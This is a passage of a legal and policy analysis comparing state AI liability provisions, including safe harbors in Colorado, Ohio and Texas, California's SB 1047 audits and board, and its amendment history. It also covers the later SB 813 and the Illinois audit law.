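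When a listed framework changes, Ohio also gives a business one year from the publication date to conform to the new version, according to the text reproduced in OBLIC's *1354.03 Cybersecurity Reasonable conformance* (2019). Colorado's act had no such period. If NIST had published a new version in March, the attorney general could have argued in April that the Denver employer's program was out of date.

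The word "reasonably" gives Ohio businesses some room for small failures, but they still have to persuade a court. An Ohio State Bar Association article says the act does not explain how a company shows that its program reasonably conforms. It adds that the company must have been following the program at the time of the breach, not just have had it on file. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's notice to its clients, warns that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process.

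Ohio's law also offers more protection in one respect. A business that proves the defense can defeat claims by the people whose data it lost, while Colorado's protections applied only when the attorney general sued.

### Texas's AI law

On June 22, 2025, Texas enacted an AI law that includes a defense based on NIST's work, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. As in Colorado's act, only the attorney general can sue, though state licensing agencies have a limited role after a court finds a violation.

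Lawyers have described the defense too broadly. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, suggests that a company escapes liability if it substantially complies with a NIST document. The statute, Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), is narrower. It protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred
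- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with the NIST document or another recognized framework

Compliance with NIST's guidance matters only when a company discovers a violation through internal review. A company that finds the violation by testing its software does not need to follow any framework.

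Texas names the latest version of the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the main framework for systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released the profile on July 26, 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is an odd choice for software that only scores job applications, but an employer could rely on the main framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as "another" recognized one.

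Unlike Colorado's defense, the Texas clause does not require the company to fix what it discovers. A company that found a violation and continued it might still claim protection, though a court would probably resist that result, perhaps by treating the later conduct as a new violation. Separately, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent another.

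The defense is generous, but few companies accused of discrimination would need it, because the Texas Business and Commerce Code prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully and provides that unequal results alone do not prove intent. If the Denver employer moved to Dallas, its skewed rejection rates would not by themselves violate the Texas law. A company that sets out to discriminate would learn little from an internal review, so the defense would be most useful to a company whose review revealed that a manager had secretly set the software to reject older people.

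Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a standard. This presumption is less useful than it sounds, because the chapter contains no express duty of reasonable care. With so many other protections, a Texas company has little legal reason to adopt NIST's guidance, even though penalties for violations that cannot be cured are $80,000 to $200,000 each.

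| | Colorado's 2024 act | Ohio | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework | Any of several cybersecurity frameworks | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework |
| How closely the company must follow it | "In compliance" | "Reasonably conforms" | "Substantially complies" |
| After a revision | New version applies at once | One year to conform | New version applies at once |
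| What else the company must show | It found the violation in a specified way and cured it | It followed its own written program | It found the violation through internal review |
| Claims it can defeat | Suits by the attorney general | Tort claims over data breaches | Suits by the attorney general |

### Whether such laws change what companies do

It is unclear how often defendants have used Ohio's defense in court, or whether the law has made businesses there more secure. A company does not have to register its program with the state, and a settlement usually leaves no ruling on whether the program was good enough. Counting the businesses that adopted a framework after 2018 would not show the law's effect, since insurers and large customers often demand the same precautions. A better test would compare similar businesses in Ohio and neighboring states before and after the law took effect.

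Texas's law is less than a year old and will be even harder to study. When a company fixes a problem within the 60 days the law allows, the attorney general cannot sue, so no court will consider whether the company followed NIST's guidance.

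## Standards, audits and the Board of Frontier Models in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 required developers to take published guidance into account, but gave them no presumption, defense or safe harbor for following it. Colorado's defense, by contrast, required a company to prove that it complied with a voluntary framework. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked mainly at the developer's own safety and security protocol and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

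### The duty to consider guidance

Section 22603(i) of SB 1047's final text required developers to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organizations. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to test advanced models and develop guidance on their risks. The Government Operations Agency handles much of the state government's internal administration, including its technology. Operators of large computing clusters had a similar duty, but the bill did not list the state agency among the sources they had to consider.

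A developer could have satisfied section 22603(i) by reading NIST's guidance on testing, deciding that it did not suit the model, and writing down why. The attorney general could still have argued that rejecting the guidance was careless. A developer that never looked at the guidance would have violated the section, but the state would have had trouble finding out.

Following guidance also gave developers little advantage in court. The bill did not list compliance with outside guidance as a separate factor, so a developer that adopted every NIST recommendation would still have had to persuade the court that this made its protocol better or its risk management more rigorous.

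SB 1047's duty to consider guidance avoided most of the constitutional difficulty with Colorado's "latest version" clause. A California developer would have had to consider new federal guidance, but that guidance could not by itself have put the developer in breach.

### The four factors

Under section 22606(b), a court deciding whether a developer had used reasonable care would have had to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously it managed the risks of critical harm. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", and the bill did not rank them. The court could also have considered other evidence, such as the cost of a missing precaution or a warning from an employee.

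Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, told Governor Newsom in a letter that August that tying protocols to liability created "real incentives" for companies to think about foreseeable risks. But the bill also required developers to carry out their protocols as written, so a developer that promised more testing had more ways to break the law, and a cautious lawyer might have advised it to promise as little as possible.

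The bill limited developers' ability to promise little by requiring the protocol to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the duty of reasonable care. Developers would also have been compared with one another, so a company that promised little would have looked worse than its rivals.

Comparing a developer's protocol fairly with those of its rivals would have been hard. The attorney general could request every developer's full protocol, but a developer defending itself would have seen only the redacted versions its rivals published, unless the court ordered more disclosure. The bill also did not define "comparably powerful", and the company with the most capable model might have had no equal. If every developer had neglected the same precaution, the comparison would have helped all of them, though a court could still have found them careless, as the court did with the tug owners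 who had no working radios.

#### A developer with a weaker protocol

Suppose SB 1047 had taken effect and a developer's protocol called for one week of cybersecurity tests by its own staff. Unlike the developer in the earlier blackout example, this one followed its protocol in full. Its staff found nothing alarming, and it released the model. Three rivals with similarly powerful models each gave outside specialists two months to look for dangerous abilities. Criminals then used the developer's model to black out part of California.

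| Factor | Evidence | Whom it would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | One week of tests, with no outside testers | The attorney general, if experts consider a week too short |
| Whether the developer followed it | Complete records of every test | The developer |
| Comparison with rivals | Three rivals tested for longer and used outsiders | The attorney general |
| Rigor of risk management | The developer's reasons for choosing one week | Either side |

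Proving that it followed its protocol would not have been enough for the developer to win, but the attorney general would also have needed to show more than that the protocol was the weakest of the four, because one of them had to be the weakest.

The outcome would probably have depended on the developer's reasons for keeping the test short. If outside specialists had tested its previous models and found nothing after the first week, a short test might have been sensible. If a manager had cut the tests to meet a launch date over an engineer's objection, the developer would probably have lost. The attorney general would have had the burden of proof, so the developer would have won if the evidence was evenly balanced.

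A presumption like Colorado's would not have helped this developer much, because the rivals' longer tests were evidence that could rebut it. A defense like Colorado's would have helped more. Under SB 1047, if the developer had discovered before any attack that its tests were too short, run longer ones and fixed the model, the correction would have been evidence of good risk management but would not have erased the original violation.

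A court could have found that a developer took reasonable care but still violated SB 1047's separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The four factors did not formally apply to that ban, although a court would probably have considered much of the same evidence.

### The annual audits

SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026, to check its compliance with section 22603, which contained most of the bill's safety duties. These included a duty to take reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to do more than check whether the developer had followed its own protocol. In the example above, even after confirming that the staff had run every test, the auditor would have had to consider whether one week was enough.

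The developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the audit required. The report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements where needed. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer had to keep the full version while the model was available and for five years afterward.

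A favorable audit report would have been useful evidence of care but would not have protected the developer from a lawsuit. An unfavorable one would not have blocked a release, though the attorney general could have used it to seek an injunction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, describes a stricter draft that would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. Legislators later dropped the certificate and moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

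The final bill required an "independent" audit but did not define independence. It did not expressly bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer or selling it other services. The Government Operations Agency was supposed to address such problems in binding rules, but these were not due until January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only the bill's general instruction to follow "best practices for auditors", and the field had hardly developed any.

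### Who would have sat on the board

Section 11547.6 created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, starting on January 1, 2026.

| Required background | Seats | Who appointed them |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community (people who publish software or models for others to use and modify) | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| AI industry | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
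| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| AI safety | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Academic expertise in AI | 2 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| None specified | 2 | Senate Rules Committee |

Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time. The governor would therefore have controlled five of the nine seats, and could also have appointed the executive officer who ran the board, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill required members to be free of outside influence and to take instructions from nobody, but one of the governor's appointees who voted against the governor's wishes would have risked dismissal.

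Board members could not hold a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, when they joined or during their term. They also could not take a job or do anything else incompatible with their duties. An employee of a company that trained covered models could hardly have met these conditions, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller AI company or someone who had left a large one and sold their shares.

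The bill set no minimum for a financial interest, so even a few shares in a covered developer might have disqualified a candidate. It also left unclear whether a developer's funding of a professor's laboratory counted as a financial interest. That question would have come up often, since many AI researchers depend on money or computing power from the largest companies.

### What the board could and could not do

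The Government Operations Agency had three tasks to complete by January 1, 2027, and to repeat every year:

- update the amounts of computing power that made a new or further-trained model a covered model
- set binding requirements for the annual audits
- issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm

None of this work could have taken effect without the board's approval. If the board had rejected new thresholds, the original ones would have stayed in force. If it had rejected the first audit rules, auditors would have continued to rely on best practices. A divided board could therefore have delayed changes but not suspended developers' duties.

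The bill required developers only to consider the agency's guidance, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" their duties. Although that wording sounds binding, a developer probably could have departed from the guidance for good reasons.

The audit rules could have given the guidance more force. If the agency had told auditors to report every departure from its recommendations, each developer would have had to explain its choices in a published report. Anthropic had objected to earlier plans for the state to issue guidance and enforce it before any harm occurred. In its August letter, it complained that some of that approach survived "in auditing and GovOps" (the agency's short name). *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) reported that this concern included the agency's power to bind private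 auditors.

The board could not license models, approve or block a release, investigate a developer, or sue one. The bill gave the attorney general, but not the board, access to unredacted protocols, full audit reports and reports of safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, overstates the board's role by describing it as an agency that would have overseen the development of the models. An earlier draft had placed a regulatory office, the Frontier Model Division, under the board, but the final bill left the board with little more than a veto over the Government Operations Agency's rules and guidance.

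SB 1047 would have divided the work among an agency that drafted rules, a board that approved them and an attorney general who enforced the law in court. In Colorado, the attorney general could have written the rules and then sued companies under them. The attorney general could have learned from complaints which rules were unclear and fixed them quickly, and voters would have known who was responsible for the rules. But the attorney general could also have tightened the conditions for the presumption of reasonable care while preparing cases in which companies would rely on it. In California, an attorney general who wanted a stricter rule would have had to persuade the agency and the board.

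This division of responsibilities had a drawback for California. The attorney general would have received the best information about failures, but the bill did not require the attorney general to share incident reports with the people who set the thresholds and wrote the guidance.

### Expertise, industry influence and adaptability

#### Expertise

SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models had seats for people who might know how much computing power makes a model dangerous, or how to test whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Lawyers in an attorney general's office are not well placed to decide these questions.

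The California Chamber of Commerce has criticized giving such work to either the attorney general or a commission. When a 2025 bill, SB 813, had the attorney general approve private AI certifiers, the Chamber wanted an office with technical expertise, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A 2026 version had a seven-member commission set AI standards. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and the many other fields that use AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

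The second objection is reasonable against a commission that covers every industry but weaker against SB 1047's board, which would have dealt with a few companies and a few kinds of catastrophe. The board's greater weakness was that its experts would not have written the rules. They could have rejected a bad draft, but the Government Operations Agency would have had to produce a better one, and the bill did not require the agency to hire AI specialists.

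#### Industry influence

The board's one industry seat and its ban on financial interests would have kept covered developers from controlling it directly. They could still have influenced the agency, which would have had to consider the views of industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies when it drafted thresholds and audit rules. Developers would probably have submitted the most detailed comments because they knew the most about the models.

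TechNet, a technology trade group, argued in the debate over SB 813 that excluding industry produces standards that are hard to apply. It wanted California to build on the work of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies can take part in those bodies, which improves the technical detail but also lets them shape the rules they will have to meet. In its 2026 objection, the Chamber praised such bodies for developing consensus "over many years". That pace would have been too slow for rules that California had to update every year.

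When SB 813 proposed a commission made up mostly of the governor's appointees, the advocacy group Encode asked that the legislature choose some members so that no branch of government had too much influence. The earlier SB 1047 would have given legislative leaders four of the nine seats on its board, although the governor's appointees could have outvoted them.

#### Adaptability

Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework must "keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 tried to do that through the annual updates. The Assembly committee explained in its June 2024 analysis why fixed thresholds would become outdated. The most advanced models at the time used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and better data and designs might one day make a model of that size dangerous. Or models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless, and testing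 them all would waste effort.

The committee was more worried about the threshold for further training, which was 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer remained responsible for a modified model until another company's training reached that threshold. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said a model's behavior begins to change after training on 50 to 100 further examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original amount. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could do so much more training before reaching the threshold.

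The agency could have lowered both computing thresholds, but not the minimum costs of $100 million and $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, a model trained with a tenth as many would cost about $10 million and would have stayed outside the bill however low the agency set the computing threshold. As computing became cheaper, even models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below the minimum cost. The agency and the board could easily have removed harmless models from the law, but they would often have needed the legislature to add dangerous ones.

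### The AI Safety Institute after 2025

SB 1047 also required California's audit rules and guidance to be "at a minimum" consistent with federal guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to develop voluntary standards with industry, test American and foreign systems for national security risks, and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center still evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the change shifted its focus from safety in general toward national security and competitiveness.

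If SB 1047 had been in force, a court would probably have treated the center as the institute under a new name. The words "at a minimum" suggest that California could have demanded more than federal guidance did, as long as its rules did not contradict that guidance. The change of mission would therefore have mattered less in California than a revision of the NIST framework would have in Colorado, where a company's defense depended on complying with the latest version. Still, a federal document that advised against a particular test could have prevented California from requiring auditors to look for that test.

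### SB 813 and voluntary verification

After the veto, California legislators repeatedly proposed independent audits of AI, then removed them from the bills. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The Assembly committee chose that date to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law had no such requirement. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the same committee wrote that California had not yet enacted any AI audit requirement. It thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits and what standards they should apply. In a letter opposing a bill on AI auditors, business groups had called the existing auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

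SB 813, which became law in September 2026, was an attempt to build that industry. The bill started out quite different, with a March 2025 version that would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A company sued over an injury would have had an affirmative defense if one of these organizations had certified the product, unless the company's misconduct was intentional.

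The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called this near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts it on the road anyway, where a car using it kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defense was unnecessary, because a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards.

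Legislators then weakened the protection in stages:

| Version | Who would have approved or now approves the outside checkers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| Amendments agreed in July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
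| Final law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not create a commission, although the website's summary still describes one. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

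The law does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations, and a company is not liable merely because it failed to meet a standard. The law also provides no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", almost the same wording SB 1047 used for its four factors. If the Fresno warehouse from the blackout example sued a developer for negligence, the developer could show the jury a favorable audit, but the jury could still find the developer careless. An audit that exposed serious problems would presumably be just as relevant and would help the warehouse.

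A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. SB 813 may be the first voluntary framework of its kind, but Illinois made audits compulsory two months earlier.

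### The audit requirement in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

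Illinois's statute sets several audit rules that SB 1047 left to a state agency. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer may protect secrets by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and by restricting their notes.

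The Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. Illinois requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but imposes no general duty of reasonable care. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checks on whether companies meet their own standards. A developer that tested its model for only one week could receive a clean report in Illinois if its plan called for one week, whereas an auditor under SB 1047 would have had to consider whether a week was enough.

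Illinois officials may also see less of the audit results. SB 1047 gave California's attorney general access to the full audit report on request, while the Illinois law lets officials request the report "with redactions". But unlike SB 1047, the Illinois law penalizes a missing audit even if nobody is harmed or endangered, with up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in both 2024 bills, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the law creates no private right of action.

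It is uncertain whether there will be enough qualified auditors by 2028. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but has no equivalent of SB 1047's board to approve detailed rules. California's new verification organizations could eventually do the audits, but the state's deadline for setting its criteria is the day the Illinois audits begin.

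Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. Anthropic's position had changed considerably since its 2024 letter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for blocking the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. His proposal went further than either SB 1047 or the Illinois law.

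Other governments are considering similar requirements. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification and that two members of Congress have released a draft federal bill. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year.

A federal law of that kind could give developers in Illinois the safe harbor that SB 1047 withheld. The Illinois law lets a state agency designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least roughly equivalent to the law's own requirements, including independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules and then follows them "shall be deemed in compliance" with the Illinois law. If it fails to follow them, it also violates the Illinois law.

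## How industry objections changed SB 1047's enforcement

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated from February 7 to September 3, 2024. Early versions required developers to send sworn statements about their models to a new state office, and let the attorney general seek large penalties before anyone had been hurt. The final version removed the office and the criminal penalties, and allowed the main penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to the public. Industry had asked for all of these changes, but several critics still opposed the bill.

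### The Frontier Model Division and its certificates

The March 20 version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or came close to having, the ability to help cause a catastrophe. A developer that could make the determination would have certified it to the division under penalty of perjury. One that could not would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, follow official guidance and certify its compliance every year.

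The division would have reviewed the certificates, issued guidance and advised the attorney general about possible violations, but it could not sue. The attorney general could then seek penalties at the same percentages as in the final bill, but calculated on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor. The committee's summary describes damages and shutdown orders as limited to cases of harm or imminent danger, but does not make clear whether that limit also applied to the penalties.

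A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the system was a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first finding it safe. The committee replied that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make the finding. Most probably could not before training, but they could still train the model with the safeguards in place. The committee had the better reading of the text, but it agreed with the coalition that parts of the bill were too vague, including the duty to follow all "covered guidance".

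### The limited duty exemption

Wiener, Roth and Stern (2024) responded within two weeks. The April 16 version of their bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities, and would be no more capable in general. The new version also shortened the list of guidance that developers had to follow, dropping the standards of standard-setting organizations, a term the coalition had called unclear, and practices recognized only by academic and nonprofit experts.

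In a May 8 letter published by the trade association SIIA (2024), ten business groups in the coalition called the new exemption "a distinction without a difference". They were largely right, because the new definition repeated the old one almost word for word, and a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before. The groups acknowledged that another amendment gave the attorney general more discretion over whether to sue, but they complained that the bill now also expressly allowed punitive damages.

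In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. That ended the argument over its definition, but not in the way the business groups wanted, since every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which helped spare smaller companies.

Developers also lost a protection that was close to a safe harbor. Under the April text, a developer that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake would be "deemed to be in compliance" with the rules on claiming it. To qualify, it had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the other duties. The final bill offered nothing similar for a developer's main duties.

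Supporters of the bill also influenced its enforcement. In the spring the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told the Senate committee that large companies should not assess themselves and asked for independent audits. The Assembly committee added an audit requirement in June.

### Perjury

The sworn certificates alarmed startup founders more than any other provision. Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, wrote an open letter opposing the bill, and more than 140 technology companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Y Combinator argued that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

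In a July 1 reply, Wiener (2024) called this categorically false. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. He added that the bill's $100 million threshold excluded startups.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful argument on August 2. It accepted that perjury requires willfulness but objected that an officer would have to swear to matters including how large the possible harms were and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail. Honest experts could disagree about these judgments. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

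Wiener was right about the law. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer did not believe the statement, which is very hard with a forecast. But even if a conviction was unlikely, an officer who feared prosecution might have signed only the most defensive document the lawyers could write.

The mid-August amendments replaced the criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). This removed the threat of jail but not the incentive to pad the statements, because the annual statement of compliance still had to cover the same uncertain risks and could become evidence in a lawsuit.

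The civil penalty for lying was also weaker than it sounded. Like the main penalty for other violations, it required harm or a threat to public safety. For example, a developer might have falsely told the state that it had run its tests for biological weapons. If an auditor discovered the lie before anyone misused the model, the state could apparently have obtained only a court order and its legal costs, unless the attorney general could show an imminent danger.

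### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean certainty. The final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care.

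Assurance concerns how much confidence the evidence supports, while care concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose a developer ran every test a careful company would run, but the results on cyberattacks were inconclusive. Under the earlier wording, the attorney general could have argued that inconclusive results provide no assurance. Under the final wording, the developer could have answered that it had done what a careful company would do.

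Courts have far more experience with the new standard than with the old one, though it was not much more precise. Much of the final approach also came from Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) proposed that if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the developer's protocol should help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators made the protocol's quality one of the four factors for the court to consider, and did not limit it to cases brought after a catastrophe.

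### Penalties before any harm

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". It wrote that the July text would let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Three weeks earlier, Wiener had told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic's description was closer to the text, because even the remedies that depended on danger did not require a catastrophe.

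Anthropic argued from its own experience. Its safety policy was the first of its kind in the industry and less than a year old. Senior staff had spent months drafting it, but the company found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so a state agency that prescribed them might choose the wrong ones. It preferred a law that let companies write their own plans and held them liable if a flaw in a plan contributed to a catastrophe.

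That approach depends on companies taking the threat of liability seriously, and it offers little to people who die in the first catastrophe. In its April analysis the Senate committee had quoted a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that rules written after concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. Anthropic did not want to wait in every case, however. It would have allowed enforcement before harm in three situations:

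- a company failed to write, publish or carry out a safety protocol
- it made materially false statements about the protocol
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety

The August amendments limited penalties more than Anthropic had proposed. A developer that published no protocol would have faced no penalty until the failure caused harm or an imminent threat, although Anthropic had been willing to let the state act immediately. The amendments limited court orders less than Anthropic had proposed, and the attorney general could still have sought an injunction over any violation. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic called that power narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach".

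Legislators also reduced the maximum penalty. In mid-June it was still a percentage of the total cost of developing the model, excluding labor. By August 2, the date of Andreessen Horowitz's letter, it was a percentage of the cost of computing power, so spending on data no longer raised it. The change probably came in the July 3 version of the bill.

### The end of the division

Almost every side of the industry objected to the Frontier Model Division. The May coalition expected it to write tests that conflicted with those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, and did not trust it to keep companies' secrets. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the division could change the computing thresholds with few limits. Anthropic thought the division's mandate was broad and vague, and doubted that people who had never built an advanced model could set standards for developers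 of such models.

In June the Assembly committee tried to address some of these objections by placing the division under a five-member board with seats for industry and the open-source community. In August legislators abolished the division, moved some of its work to the Government Operations Agency, and kept an enlarged board to approve that agency's rules. They also adopted something close to Anthropic's proposal on documents. Developers would publish a redacted protocol and keep the full one, instead of filing everything with a regulator.

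Abolishing the division removed the attorney general's technical adviser but no power to punish developers, since the division could not sue. The attorney general would have received developers' reports directly, but no office would have had the duty to read them closely and point out suspicious test results. A company worried about an inexperienced regulator might reasonably have preferred this arrangement, though it would also have made violations easier to miss.

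### Responsibility for modified open models

Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change it. Critics said SB 1047 would make this too risky because developers would have to answer for changes they could not control. In a letter to Wiener, Meta called the developer's obligations "disproportionate" for this reason, Government Technology reported. In the same letter, Meta objected to a mandate "to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

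Y Combinator said the bill's "kill switch" requirement could in practice ban open models, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener replied that the requirement was never meant to cover such copies and that recent amendments made this explicit. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the phrase "controlled by a developer" limited the requirement only for derivatives of a covered model, not for the covered model itself. Wiener had the better argument, because the June text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative and so exempted downloaded copies outside the developer's control.

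Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would become subject to the law. The bill's definition of a developer contradicted this, since it included only companies that trained a covered model or retrained one with an enormous amount of computing power. But the firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for retraining. Anthropic had suggested a minimum of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and legislators adopted only the $10 million figure.

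That amendment protected startups that built on other companies' models but did little for the companies that released them. The original developer remained responsible for smaller modifications, the ones critics worried about most. The business groups wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. Anthropic disagreed, arguing that a laptop's manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

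Anthropic's comparison works well for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, but less well for a published model, which a skilled user can retrain until it stops refusing harmful requests. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to judge before release whether it could reasonably expect such retraining and how bad the result might be. Changing the penalties would not have made this demanding duty easier to meet, so the only way to satisfy the objection was to narrow the duty.

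### Reactions to the August amendments

Anthropic wrote on August 21 that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic was not certain of this, and it listed requests that legislators had not granted, including more time to report safety incidents.

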